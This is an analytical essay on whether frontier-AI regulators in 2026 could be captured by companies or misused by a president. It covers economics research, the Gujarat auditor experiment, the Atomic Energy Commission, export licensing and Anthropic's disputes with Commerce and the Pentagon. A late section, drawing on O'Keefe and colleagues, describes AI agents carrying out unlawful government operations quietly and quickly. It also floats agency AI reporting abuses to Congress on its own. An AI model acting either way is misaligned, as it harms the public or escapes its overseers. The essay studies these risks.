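Suppose a rule costs each of 250 million adults $4 a year and brings each of five AI companies $200 million a year. Few voters will spend an evening fighting the rule to save $4, but each company can offer politicians campaign money and other help in return for it. A legislator who refuses will face five determined opponents and gain few supporters. Stigler also conjectured that concentrated industries can put more money into campaigns for favorable rules. Frontier AI is very concentrated, with about five companies in the FRONTIER Act's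 top tier.

He expected powerful industries to want control over new competitors more than cash, because newcomers would share any subsidy, whereas licensing could keep them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

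His statistics are less striking than his examples. As he predicted, states set looser truck weight limits where trucks threatened the railways less. But they also set looser limits where the roads were better, as a regulator trying to protect the roads would have done. When he tested his theory on the licensing of 11 occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

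Stigler also named three limits on what an industry can get: politicians favour small firms, formal procedures cause expensive delays, and powerful outsiders demand a hearing. None of these did much to restrain the large AI developers in 2026, when they sent the White House their edits to a draft framework that smaller companies had not seen.

### What would count as proof

A rule can help large companies and still be good for the public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) cites economist Sam Peltzman's example of drug testing. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones. A compulsory test for frontier models would probably have the same side effect, no matter who asked for it.

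Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore want to see three things before anyone concludes that an industry has captured a regulator:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

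A company's motive to capture an agency is not enough to show that it did so. Scholars have long quoted an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, to the president of a railway. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railways' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commission did.

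The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find little proof that the airlines caused the policy. They accept that their standard may miss real cases, but think false accusations are the more common mistake. An agency that doesn't meet the definition may therefore still be captured, if its industry left no evidence.

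Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, companies have made the regulation worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or completely replaced. Companies can also persuade an agency to relax its rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think this has been more typical of recent decades than the barriers to competition that worried Stigler. As a possible example, they cite federal bank regulators who ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks.

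### The cut from 90 days to 30

The June 2026 executive order is a good AI test case. An early draft gave the government 90 days' access to a new model, and the final order gave it up to 30 days.

It is reasonable to think that the public interest lies in giving officials enough time to find a model's dangerous abilities before it spreads. Somebody could disprove this, for instance by showing that waiting for the model hurts defenders more than the extra time helps testers.

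The cut moved policy towards what the companies wanted, but it is less clear that this was away from the public interest, because 30 days may be enough. Government testers examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released it to the public 13 days after the limited release began. This is weak evidence that 30 days is enough, because a quick test can miss things.

The case fails on the last requirement because there is too little evidence that industry caused the change. Just Security cites press reports that the shorter period was critical to easing the industry's doubts. But presidential advisers had also lobbied for it, and they may have wanted it anyway to stay ahead of China. Only the memos and meeting notes behind the two versions could show whose argument prevailed.

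The order shows how much access the companies had. The text published by the White House assigns the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber-defence agency to lead the work on the framework. Just Security notes that they were to design it "with AI developers" and that the order mentions no other outside group. Such access makes influence easy, but does not prove that the companies used it against the public.

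### Seventeen interviews about influence

Companies rarely publish what they say to officials, so researchers have asked people who observe these exchanges. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with people at European or British think tanks. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

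| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence over academics | 10 | Paying for university laboratories |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Politicians deferring to famous executives |
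| Influence over the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and jointly hosted events |

A former congressional staffer explained why companies like to argue about technical details by comparing these arguments to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more statistics and can produce new ones at will. An agency without its own testers would have the same difficulty with an AI developer.

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all. Only three talked about companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those three thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. The interviewees' main worry was therefore corrosive capture, in which companies weaken regulation, whereas Stigler had worried about barriers to entry. Most did not believe companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

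The study cannot show whether any of these channels changed a rule. Wei and colleagues did not choose the interviewees at random, and showed them a list of possible channels before asking which mattered. The table therefore shows what informed outsiders noticed and worried about in early 2024, when the United States was not yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

Lobbying figures have a similar weakness, since they measure how hard companies tried to influence government but not how often they succeeded. Wei and colleagues report that the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent between 2022 and 2023, and that industry had hired 85 percent of them.

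Newer research describes corporate influence in more detail but offers little evidence of its effects. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examined news coverage of major AI events. It found 27 patterns of corporate influence, similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News stories can document what companies did, but they seldom show whether officials would have decided differently without that influence.

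Industry's ties to academics matter because a regulator might turn to a university for independent advice. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a large majority of computer science professors have worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. It also found that a prominent article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

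The interviewees disagreed about how much it matters when staff move between government and industry. Some expected more such moves once there were rules to interpret, because companies would value the people who had written them. In 2026, Scott Kupor, who had worked at a venture-capital firm, joined the Super Intelligence Force, and Anthropic promised to place its own engineers alongside the government's testers. But the administration also dropped Collin Burns as head of the testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic, which reduced one risk of capture and also deprived the centre of an expert.

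### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to prevent capture comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. The state's regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

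Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

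- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

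The researchers also rechecked some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. For particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit when 59 percent did, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

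Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, or 23 percentage points. Firms that worked under both the old and new rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so false reports under the old rules did not come only from a few dishonest firms.

The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an honest report reached the regulator.

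The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks alone do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to get hired, and random assignment also needs a fee that covers the work. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

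### From factories to frontier models

In Gujarat, companies hired their own auditors, and licensing rules and the threat of decertification did not stop false reports. AI companies are about to have the same relationship with their auditors. The White House accord calls the auditors "independent", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, but each developer hires its own. The largest developers would also hire their own under the FRONTIER Act, which has licensing and decertification provisions similar to Gujarat's that may not be enough to prevent false reports.

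Kupor, the Force's vice chair, suggested in October that outside auditors might report to company boards while the government could still verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Verification could work like Gujarat's back-checks, but the auditor would still depend on the company for its next contract.

A fuller version would be fairly easy to design. An agency could assign evaluators to models and pay the evaluators from a levy like the one Thomas proposes. A second team could then repeat some of the tests without warning. If Halden's evaluator had overlooked Corvus's ability to write attack code, the second team might have found it before the model went on sale.

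Other features of Gujarat are harder to copy. The auditors there measured known pollutants against fixed limits, and the engineering colleges used the same equipment. Two honest AI evaluators can get different answers from the same model because one wrote better prompts or spent longer on them, so a disagreement would not prove that either was biased. Paying evaluators to agree with the back-check could lead both teams to run the same shallow tests.

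AI also has far fewer companies and evaluators than Gujarat, which had hundreds of small plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. If five developers each released two major models a year, checking one in five would mean only two back-checks, so the second team would need to test nearly every model. The same few evaluators would keep meeting the same few companies. Those companies could offer them far better jobs than a textile plant could, and assigning evaluators at random would not remove that temptation.

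Finally, the plants had a reason to respond to honest reports because Gujarat's regulator could have their electricity cut off. CAISSI has no power to punish a developer for a bad result.

### Regulators that resist, and companies that cry capture

Gujarat's regulator was willing to punish polluters, so it was not simply serving industry. The researchers linked 8,627 of its inspections to 4,269 later actions, from warning letters to orders cutting off a plant's power. But audits it knew to be unreliable were of little use to it. An agency with bad information may look much like one captured by companies from the outside, but the remedy is different.

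The studies that Carpenter and Moss collected, mostly of American agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Transportation, found that capture was far from complete in each case. Agencies can also listen to companies and then refuse them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments from well-funded groups only to reject them.

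Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments to ten federal agencies on AI. In comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, although earlier scholars had warned that companies could overwhelm officials with technical material. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is reassuring about public comments, though other work that Tran and colleagues cite finds that businesses have more influence than others over final rules. It offers little reassurance about the White House framework, which companies discussed with officials in private.

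The government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI in June is the clearest sign in AI of resistance to capture. But Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had raised the alarm about Fable 5, and a government can be tough on one company because it is listening to another.

Companies can also use the fear of capture to avoid regulation. Carpenter and Moss complain that Stigler and many who followed him moved too quickly from finding capture to recommending deregulation. If capture is weak, abolishing the agency leaves the public worse off. Wei and colleagues doubt that some accusations of capture in AI policy are sincere, including statements by Andreessen Horowitz, Kupor's former firm. The firm had also promised to donate to candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation.

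The warning can still be sincere and correct. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from AI may expose them to capture, because the lawmakers have to learn about the technology from the dominant companies. Their ignorance is a stronger reason to give an agency its own experts than to have no agency, since officials without one still get their information from the same companies.

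Yeni Şafak reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned Congress about capture in September, but his own department had helped write the unpublished White House framework. Publishing the framework would have done more to prevent capture than the warning did.

An experiment like Gujarat's could settle much of the argument about AI. An agency would have two evaluators test each new model, one chosen and paid by the developer and the other assigned at random and paid from a common fund. A third team with no ties to the industry would then look for dangers that either had missed. Both evaluators would miss some because the tests are immature, so the agency would compare how many each missed. If the evaluators chosen by developers missed no more than those assigned at random, Hassabis and Thomas would have a good case for keeping the experts close. If they missed many more, and mostly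 dangers that would have delayed a release, the case for separating evaluators from the companies they evaluate would be as strong for AI as it was for Gujarat's factories.

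## Do rival agencies and civil servants restrain a lead agency?

Paying evaluators from a common fund makes it harder for a company to win over the people who test its models. A second agency might also help, because a company that had captured the first would still have to face the second. The second agency might refuse to go along with an order that a president wanted for improper reasons. Whether it would do either depends on what each agency knows and who can dismiss its leaders.

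### Two officials and two flaws

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, assume that regulators will do a company favours if it rewards them well enough. They show that dividing the monitoring among several such regulators can leave the public better off, because each regulator has less opportunity to make a deal with the company.

Suppose Corvus may have two flaws, one that helps with cyberattacks and one that helps with biological weapons. Releasing it is worth $10 million to Halden if officials report no flaw, $4 million if they report one, and nothing if they report both. An official who runs both tests knows what her silence is worth to Halden. If Corvus has one flaw, she can ask for up to $6 million in favours, such as a well-paid future job. If it has both, she can ask for up to $10 million. To keep her honest, the public has to make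 reporting the flaws worth at least as much to her as those favours, through pay, promotion or fear of prosecution.

Now suppose two officials divide the tests and neither knows the other's results. The cyber official finds a flaw. Hiding it is worth $6 million to Halden if Corvus has no other flaw, but only $4 million if her colleague is about to report a second one. She doesn't know which is true, so she can ask Halden for at most $4 million without risking a refusal. Keeping officials honest therefore costs $4 million instead of $6 million when there is one flaw, and $8 million instead of $10 million when there are two.

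This saving disappears if the officials collude with each other. Once they compare results, they know as much as the single official did and can ask for $10 million to hide both flaws, which is more than the $8 million they would get for honesty. The result also depends on the officials making only what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the company would accept whatever it has to hide. If an official could ask for $6 million and report the flaw when Halden refused, she would lose nothing by trying.

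The model deals only with capture. If a president orders both officials to find a flaw that isn't there, splitting the information between them does not help.

### Checks inside the executive branch

Legal scholars have given more thought to the president. Katyal (2006) wrote *Internal Separation of Powers* after the September 11 attacks, when Congress was doing little to limit the war on terror. He argues that Congress can rarely restrain the president, because reversing a presidential decision usually takes a new law, which the president can veto. He therefore proposes building rivalry into the executive branch. Agencies would have overlapping duties, a statute would require them to consult one another, and an impartial official would settle their disputes. The president could still overrule them all, but reports to Congress would make that harder.

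Katyal also wants stronger protection for career staff, modeled on the State Department's Dissent Channel. Since 1971, any officer in an embassy has been able to send a written objection past the ambassador to the department's policy planners, who pass it to the secretary of state. The department must normally acknowledge it within two days and reply in full within two months. Congress has not written such a channel into law for a CAISSI tester who thought the case against Corvus was invented.

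Katyal concedes that a strong president can block two agencies almost as easily as one, and gives three reasons why overlap between agencies failed as a check after 2001. The White House left agencies out, for instance by hiding the final plan for military trials from the secretary of state. Political pressure weakened the advice of the agencies that the White House did consult. And the Justice Department office that settles legal questions for the executive branch had lost its independence.

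In *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, Michaels (2015) argues that an agency's political leaders face a different set of rivals. They share power with the agency's civil servants and with the public, who can comment on draft rules and sue. Michaels thinks these rivals restrain leaders more reliably than Congress does, because they are there every day. He cites figures showing that in the early New Deal the executive branch had about 10 civilian employees for each person working for Congress, and that in 2010 it had nearly 44.

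Michaels's account suits ordinary regulation better than it suits frontier AI in 2026. Secrecy kept most of the public out of the White House framework, which left civil servants to act as the check, and their position is getting weaker. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, reports that a February 2026 rule created a class of career posts whose holders the government can dismiss at will, and that an executive order put it into effect in June. Michaels also warns that contracting out public work combines state and commercial power. Anthropic's promise to put its own engineers beside the government's evaluators is a small example, since those engineers have no duty to resist a bad order and some reason to please both Anthropic and the government.

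### What shared authority costs

*Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) opens with President Barack Obama's joke that the Interior Department handles salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department handles them in salt water. Such divisions can waste money, leave gaps that no agency covers, and lead agencies to work against each other. Critics blamed poor coordination for failures before September 11 and after Hurricane Katrina. Freeman and Rossi nonetheless doubt that merging agencies would solve the problem, and prefer to make them coordinate.

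Laws can give other agencies a say in an agency's decisions in ways that differ greatly in strength. The weakest laws let the agency choose whether to consult another, or require it to consult but let it ignore the advice. Stronger laws require it to respond to the advice publicly, or to follow the advice unless it can justify doing otherwise. The strongest require the other agency's agreement. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are near the weak end, because both would require only consultation before an emergency order.

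Coordination also conflicts with the economists' model. Freeman and Rossi want agencies to share what they know, while Laffont and Martimort's result depends on keeping regulators' information separate. Agencies could do both by testing Corvus separately, each filing a signed result that it cannot later alter, and only then meeting to decide what to do. In an emergency this might add a few hours, which seems acceptable.

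*Congress's Agency Coordination* (Shah, 2018) argues that when a statute requires agencies to coordinate, it can give ordinary departments some of the insulation from the president that independent commissions have. Shah treats this partly as a problem, because it blurs who is responsible and may interfere with the president's role as head of the administration.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

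The closest precedent for a lead AI agency is the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw American nuclear power. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and gave the AEC the job of both encouraging them and keeping their plants safe. A single congressional committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, handled nearly all the nuclear legislation. Most of its nine senators and nine representatives wanted nuclear power to succeed.

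In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The AEC's own safety advisers thought there was too little evidence that it could run there safely. The AEC withheld their letter and issued a construction permit. Congress learned of the objection from Thomas Murray, a dissenting commissioner, and in 1957 it made the AEC publish its advisers' reports. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. Even a sympathetic congressional committee could react when the AEC hid something from it, but it needed an insider to find out. It also left the AEC in charge of both promoting and regulating nuclear power.

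Congress finally separated the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) regulatory and promotional roles in 1974. By then, experts at the government's own laboratories had testified that they doubted the AEC's rules for emergency cooling, and a court had faulted its environmental reviews in the Calvert Cliffs case. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety. Another body, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research, promotion and nuclear weapons. Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977 and divided its work among several committees.

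After the split, the people who could close a plant no longer worked for an agency with a duty to get plants built. But the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and many of its habits. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the problem and cut back the emergency cooling. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, spent months trying to interest his superiors in the plant's problems, and did not get to see two commissioners until March 1979. Six days later the same sequence of faults began the accident at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC.

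The split also left out the government's own weapons plants, where the Department of Energy judged the safety of work it was paying for. In June 1989 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver, and the contractor later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. Executive agencies can therefore check one another under the same president, but they may do so late, as at Rocky Flats, which had been running since the early 1950s.

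The Commerce Department now has duties much like the AEC's. It promotes American technology abroad and decides which exports to forbid. The FRONTIER Act would put the new AI safety office there too. Moving that office elsewhere would formally remove the conflict, but the AEC's history suggests that the new agency would also need new staff and a way for someone like Creswell to reach its leaders quickly. A national AI project would be more like Rocky Flats than a private power plant, so separating the regulator from the promoter would achieve little unless the regulator also had authority over the government's own work.

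### How an export licence moves between departments

Export licensing has an unusually detailed system for settling disputes between agencies. Under Executive Order 12981, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, the Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any licence application that Commerce receives. They have 30 days to recommend approving or denying it, and Commerce treats silence as agreement. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of stages, and a department that loses at one stage has five days to appeal to the next.

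| Stage | Who takes part | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | Officials from the four departments | The chair, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints, decides after hearing the others |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries | Majority vote |
| Export Administration Review Board | Cabinet secretaries | Majority vote |
| President | The president | Alone |

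The departments should settle a case or send it to the president within 90 days. An official in a Senate-confirmed post must sign any appeal. This discourages trivial disputes, but it also requires one of the president's appointees to be willing to object.

The June letter to Anthropic did not have to go through these stages, because they apply to licence applications and the letter imposed the licence requirement. If Anthropic had applied for a licence, Defense, State and Energy would have had a formal right to appeal, but Commerce instead restored access by dropping the requirement. Lutnick wrote on June 26 that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Executive Order 12981 gave the other departments no right to appeal that decision.

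Other agencies may still have had a say, because one of the letter's legal grounds was the power to control emerging technologies. Under the 2018 export control law, that power applies to technologies that Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies have identified through a joint process, which includes public comment. Nobody outside the government knows whether the agencies identified Anthropic's models this way. Commerce did not answer questions about its authority, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Reddie describes a "frenzied process" inside the administration, which sounds unlike a joint process with time for comments. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined a meeting with Anthropic at Commerce, but only three days after the letter.

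### Rivals with one president

Several US agencies have reasons to disagree about frontier models. CAISSI wants good tests, the NSA wants to understand and use cyber abilities, and the Pentagon wants models without restrictions on military work. The Treasury worries about attacks on banks, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies that deceive customers. Their interests diverged in 2026, but there is little sign that any of them stopped another from acting improperly.

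The government's testers seem to have had the least influence. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received its approval, The Straits Times reports. Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Lutnick effectively shut the model down. If the source is right, the approval did not protect Anthropic. The source has an interest in saying so, and Amazon's report may have given officials a good reason to reconsider. Either way, the testers worked in Lutnick's department, and no law required him to consult them before acting.

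A different problem arose in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports* says the dispute had been easing in other parts of the government before the June letter. Those agencies evidently did not share the Pentagon's view, but they had not made it withdraw the "supply-chain risk" label. Nextgov, which published Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), also reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so some of the government's best judges of cyber risk lost access to a leading cyber model because of their own department's dispute.

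The FTC was the most plausible outsider until June, when the Supreme Court let presidents dismiss its commissioners at will.

Rival agencies could restrain a lead agency that made a mistake, or that had grown too close to a company without the president's knowledge, because they have different information and would gain by exposing the problem. But once the president has chosen a side, an agency head who objects risks dismissal, and the president can leave the agency out of the next meeting. Rivalry between agencies under one president therefore protects better against capture by companies than against political misuse.

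### When software replaces reluctant staff

Officials can sometimes stop a president by threatening to resign. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of a secret surveillance programme, and the White House renewed the programme anyway. The acting attorney general, James Comey, the FBI director, Robert Mueller, and several colleagues prepared to resign. President George W. Bush then agreed to changes. He could have replaced them all, but that would have taken time and attracted public attention.

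In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein say they think capable AI would weaken the check that civil servants provide. They point out that presidents now depend on people who have their own consciences and careers. The law protects officials who refuse to break it, and a later administration may prosecute those who do not refuse. An AI agent does not worry about its career or prosecution unless someone designs it to behave as if it did. Agencies would also build their systems to keep secrets, so an abuse that a clerk might have leaked could stay hidden. A group of agents could also finish an unlawful operation before a judge had time to stop it.

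AI could weaken civil servants' ability to restrain a lead AI agency early, because much of the agency's work consists of testing software, reading logs and drafting documents, which AI agents already do well. If agents could test Corvus, write the legal justification and watch for violations, a president who wanted to punish Halden might need the cooperation of only two or three people, none of whom would need the expertise to see that the evidence was weak.

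AI replacing officials who would object is still mostly a forecast. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", but these counts don't show whether any system has replaced such an official. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works.

The government could instead buy systems that refuse unlawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agency's AI could obey court orders automatically, or report certain abuses to Congress on its own. But the executive branch writes the specifications for what it buys, so a president who disliked these features could leave them out unless Congress required them. The systems would also make mistakes about the law, so somebody would need the power to correct them without being able to switch the safeguard off altogether.

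The company that supplies the model might also refuse, as Anthropic did over the two military uses. As agencies rely more on AI, some of the power to refuse could pass from thousands of civil servants to a few developers. A lead agency that regulated those developers could threaten them until they removed their restrictions. A developer whose model did most of the agency's work would also have a new way to influence the agency.

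Caputo is more hopeful, because AI could also help the people who oversee an agency. Judges and congressional staff could use it to search a huge record for the assumptions behind a decision, a job that now takes scarce experts. Caputo would make agencies keep a file on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, test results and changes. Courts would give more weight to decisions from agencies that had audited their systems properly. These measures would help most with decisions that leave a record, and less with a telephone call giving a company 90 minutes to act.

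### Auditors inside and outside the agency

An agency can also set up an internal audit unit whose only job is to check its work. The unit would see the files first and could correct mistakes within days. But its staff would work for the person whose decisions they were reviewing, so it would be better at finding carelessness than abuse.

Inspectors general have more protection. Under a 1978 law, they can demand an agency's records and report to both Congress and the agency's head, but they cannot reverse a decision. The Secretary of Defense can block some of their investigations on national security grounds, but must then explain why to Congress. A president can dismiss most inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump removed about 17 at once without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues cite these firings as one reason to doubt that the country is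 ready for AI to strengthen the executive branch further.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is harder for a president to control, because its head serves for 15 years and only Congress can remove him or her. Congress could have the GAO review each emergency order and a random sample of cases in which the lead agency did nothing, in addition to the reports on private assessors that the FRONTIER Act calls for.

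The random sample matters because a captured agency often issues no order that could be reviewed. Suppose the agency closes 200 reports of dangerous models in a year, 20 of them wrongly. If the GAO picks 30 of the 200 at random, it has about a 97 percent chance of picking at least one of the mistakes. A company could not know in advance whether the auditors would open its file. The auditors would still have to recognise the mistake, so they would need security clearances and a few testers of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether the GAO and the inspectors general have the skills and powers to oversee the government's own use of AI, and judging another agency's model tests would be at least as hard.

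Records that could settle much of the argument about rival agencies probably already exist. A House committee released the licence files for Nvidia's H200 chips in November, and Congress could ask for the full record of every large AI export decision since 2025, including the June letter. The record should show when Defense, State or Energy objected and whether Commerce then changed its position. Researchers could compare the cases in which the president had already taken a position with those in which he had not. If the departments objected and prevailed as often after he had taken a position, rival agencies restrain presidents as well as one another. If their objections stopped or began to fail, rivalry restrains only the lead agency, and a check on the president has to come from outside the executive branch.

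## Do courts restrain a lead agency in time?

Federal judges are the most obvious check on a president from outside the executive branch. A president cannot dismiss them, and officials usually obey their orders. But judges can act only when someone with a right to sue brings a case, and a developer loses customers every day its model is off the market.

### How a company challenges an order

Halden would need standing to sue, which means showing that the order hurts it and that a ruling could repair the harm. An order to withdraw Corvus would easily meet this test. The agency's action must also be final, meaning that officials have finished deciding and their decision has legal consequences. Courts often can't review informal pressure, such as the White House's request to OpenAI, because it doesn't meet this second requirement.

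Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a judge can overturn an agency's action if it goes beyond the agency's statute, violates the Constitution, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary and capricious". For the last test, the judge checks whether officials considered the important evidence and gave an explanation that fits it. The judge normally looks only at the record officials had when they decided, so officials cannot win by finding better reasons afterwards.

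Halden could not wait for a full ruling, so it would first ask for a preliminary injunction, which suspends the order while the case continues. It would have to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that suspending the order is fair to both sides and good for the public. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or two, which usually lasts no more than 14 days.

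All this helps a company that has received an order, but an outside tester whose report the agency ignored has almost no case. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A judge can force an agency to act only if a statute requires a specific action. Courts therefore protect much better against an agency that exceeds its powers than against one that fails to act because it has been captured by the industry it regulates.

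### What export law takes away

The June letter to Anthropic rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export-control functions from the APA's rules on public comment and judicial review (50 U.S.C. 4821). So a company can't ask a judge whether an export order is arbitrary, however weak the evidence for it.

A company can still argue only that the order violates the Constitution, for instance by punishing the company for its opinions, or that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. An ordinary misreading of the statute does not make an action *ultra vires*. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared *ultra vires* claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

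A Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, sued after Commerce restricted its access to US goods in 2020 over alleged forced labour. It argued that the 2018 Act did not allow restrictions on human-rights grounds. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown a clear enough violation.

Anthropic would have had a better argument. The letter cut off people who used Anthropic's models over the internet, and Commerce had earlier advised that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. Commerce's only earlier controls on AI models, in the diffusion rule of January 2025, covered just the weights of some advanced models, and Commerce had decided not to enforce them. But the 2018 Act does let Commerce control emerging technologies, so a judge might well have found the letter aggressive but not *ultra vires*.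 Mayer Brown's account mentions one lawsuit, from the customer with employees in Canada, and Commerce lifted the controls itself. A victory might have helped only that customer. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that injunctions should generally protect only the people who sue. It left open whether judges may still cancel a whole agency action under the APA, but export law rules that out for export controls.

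### Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon

The best evidence on how courts handle such disputes comes from the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. The company had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security.

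More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then posted that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal decisions, dated March 3, relied on two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Congress requires challenges under the second statute to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

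In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Lin issued her final ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on August 27. It describes a thin record, in which the whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Michael wrote it after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.

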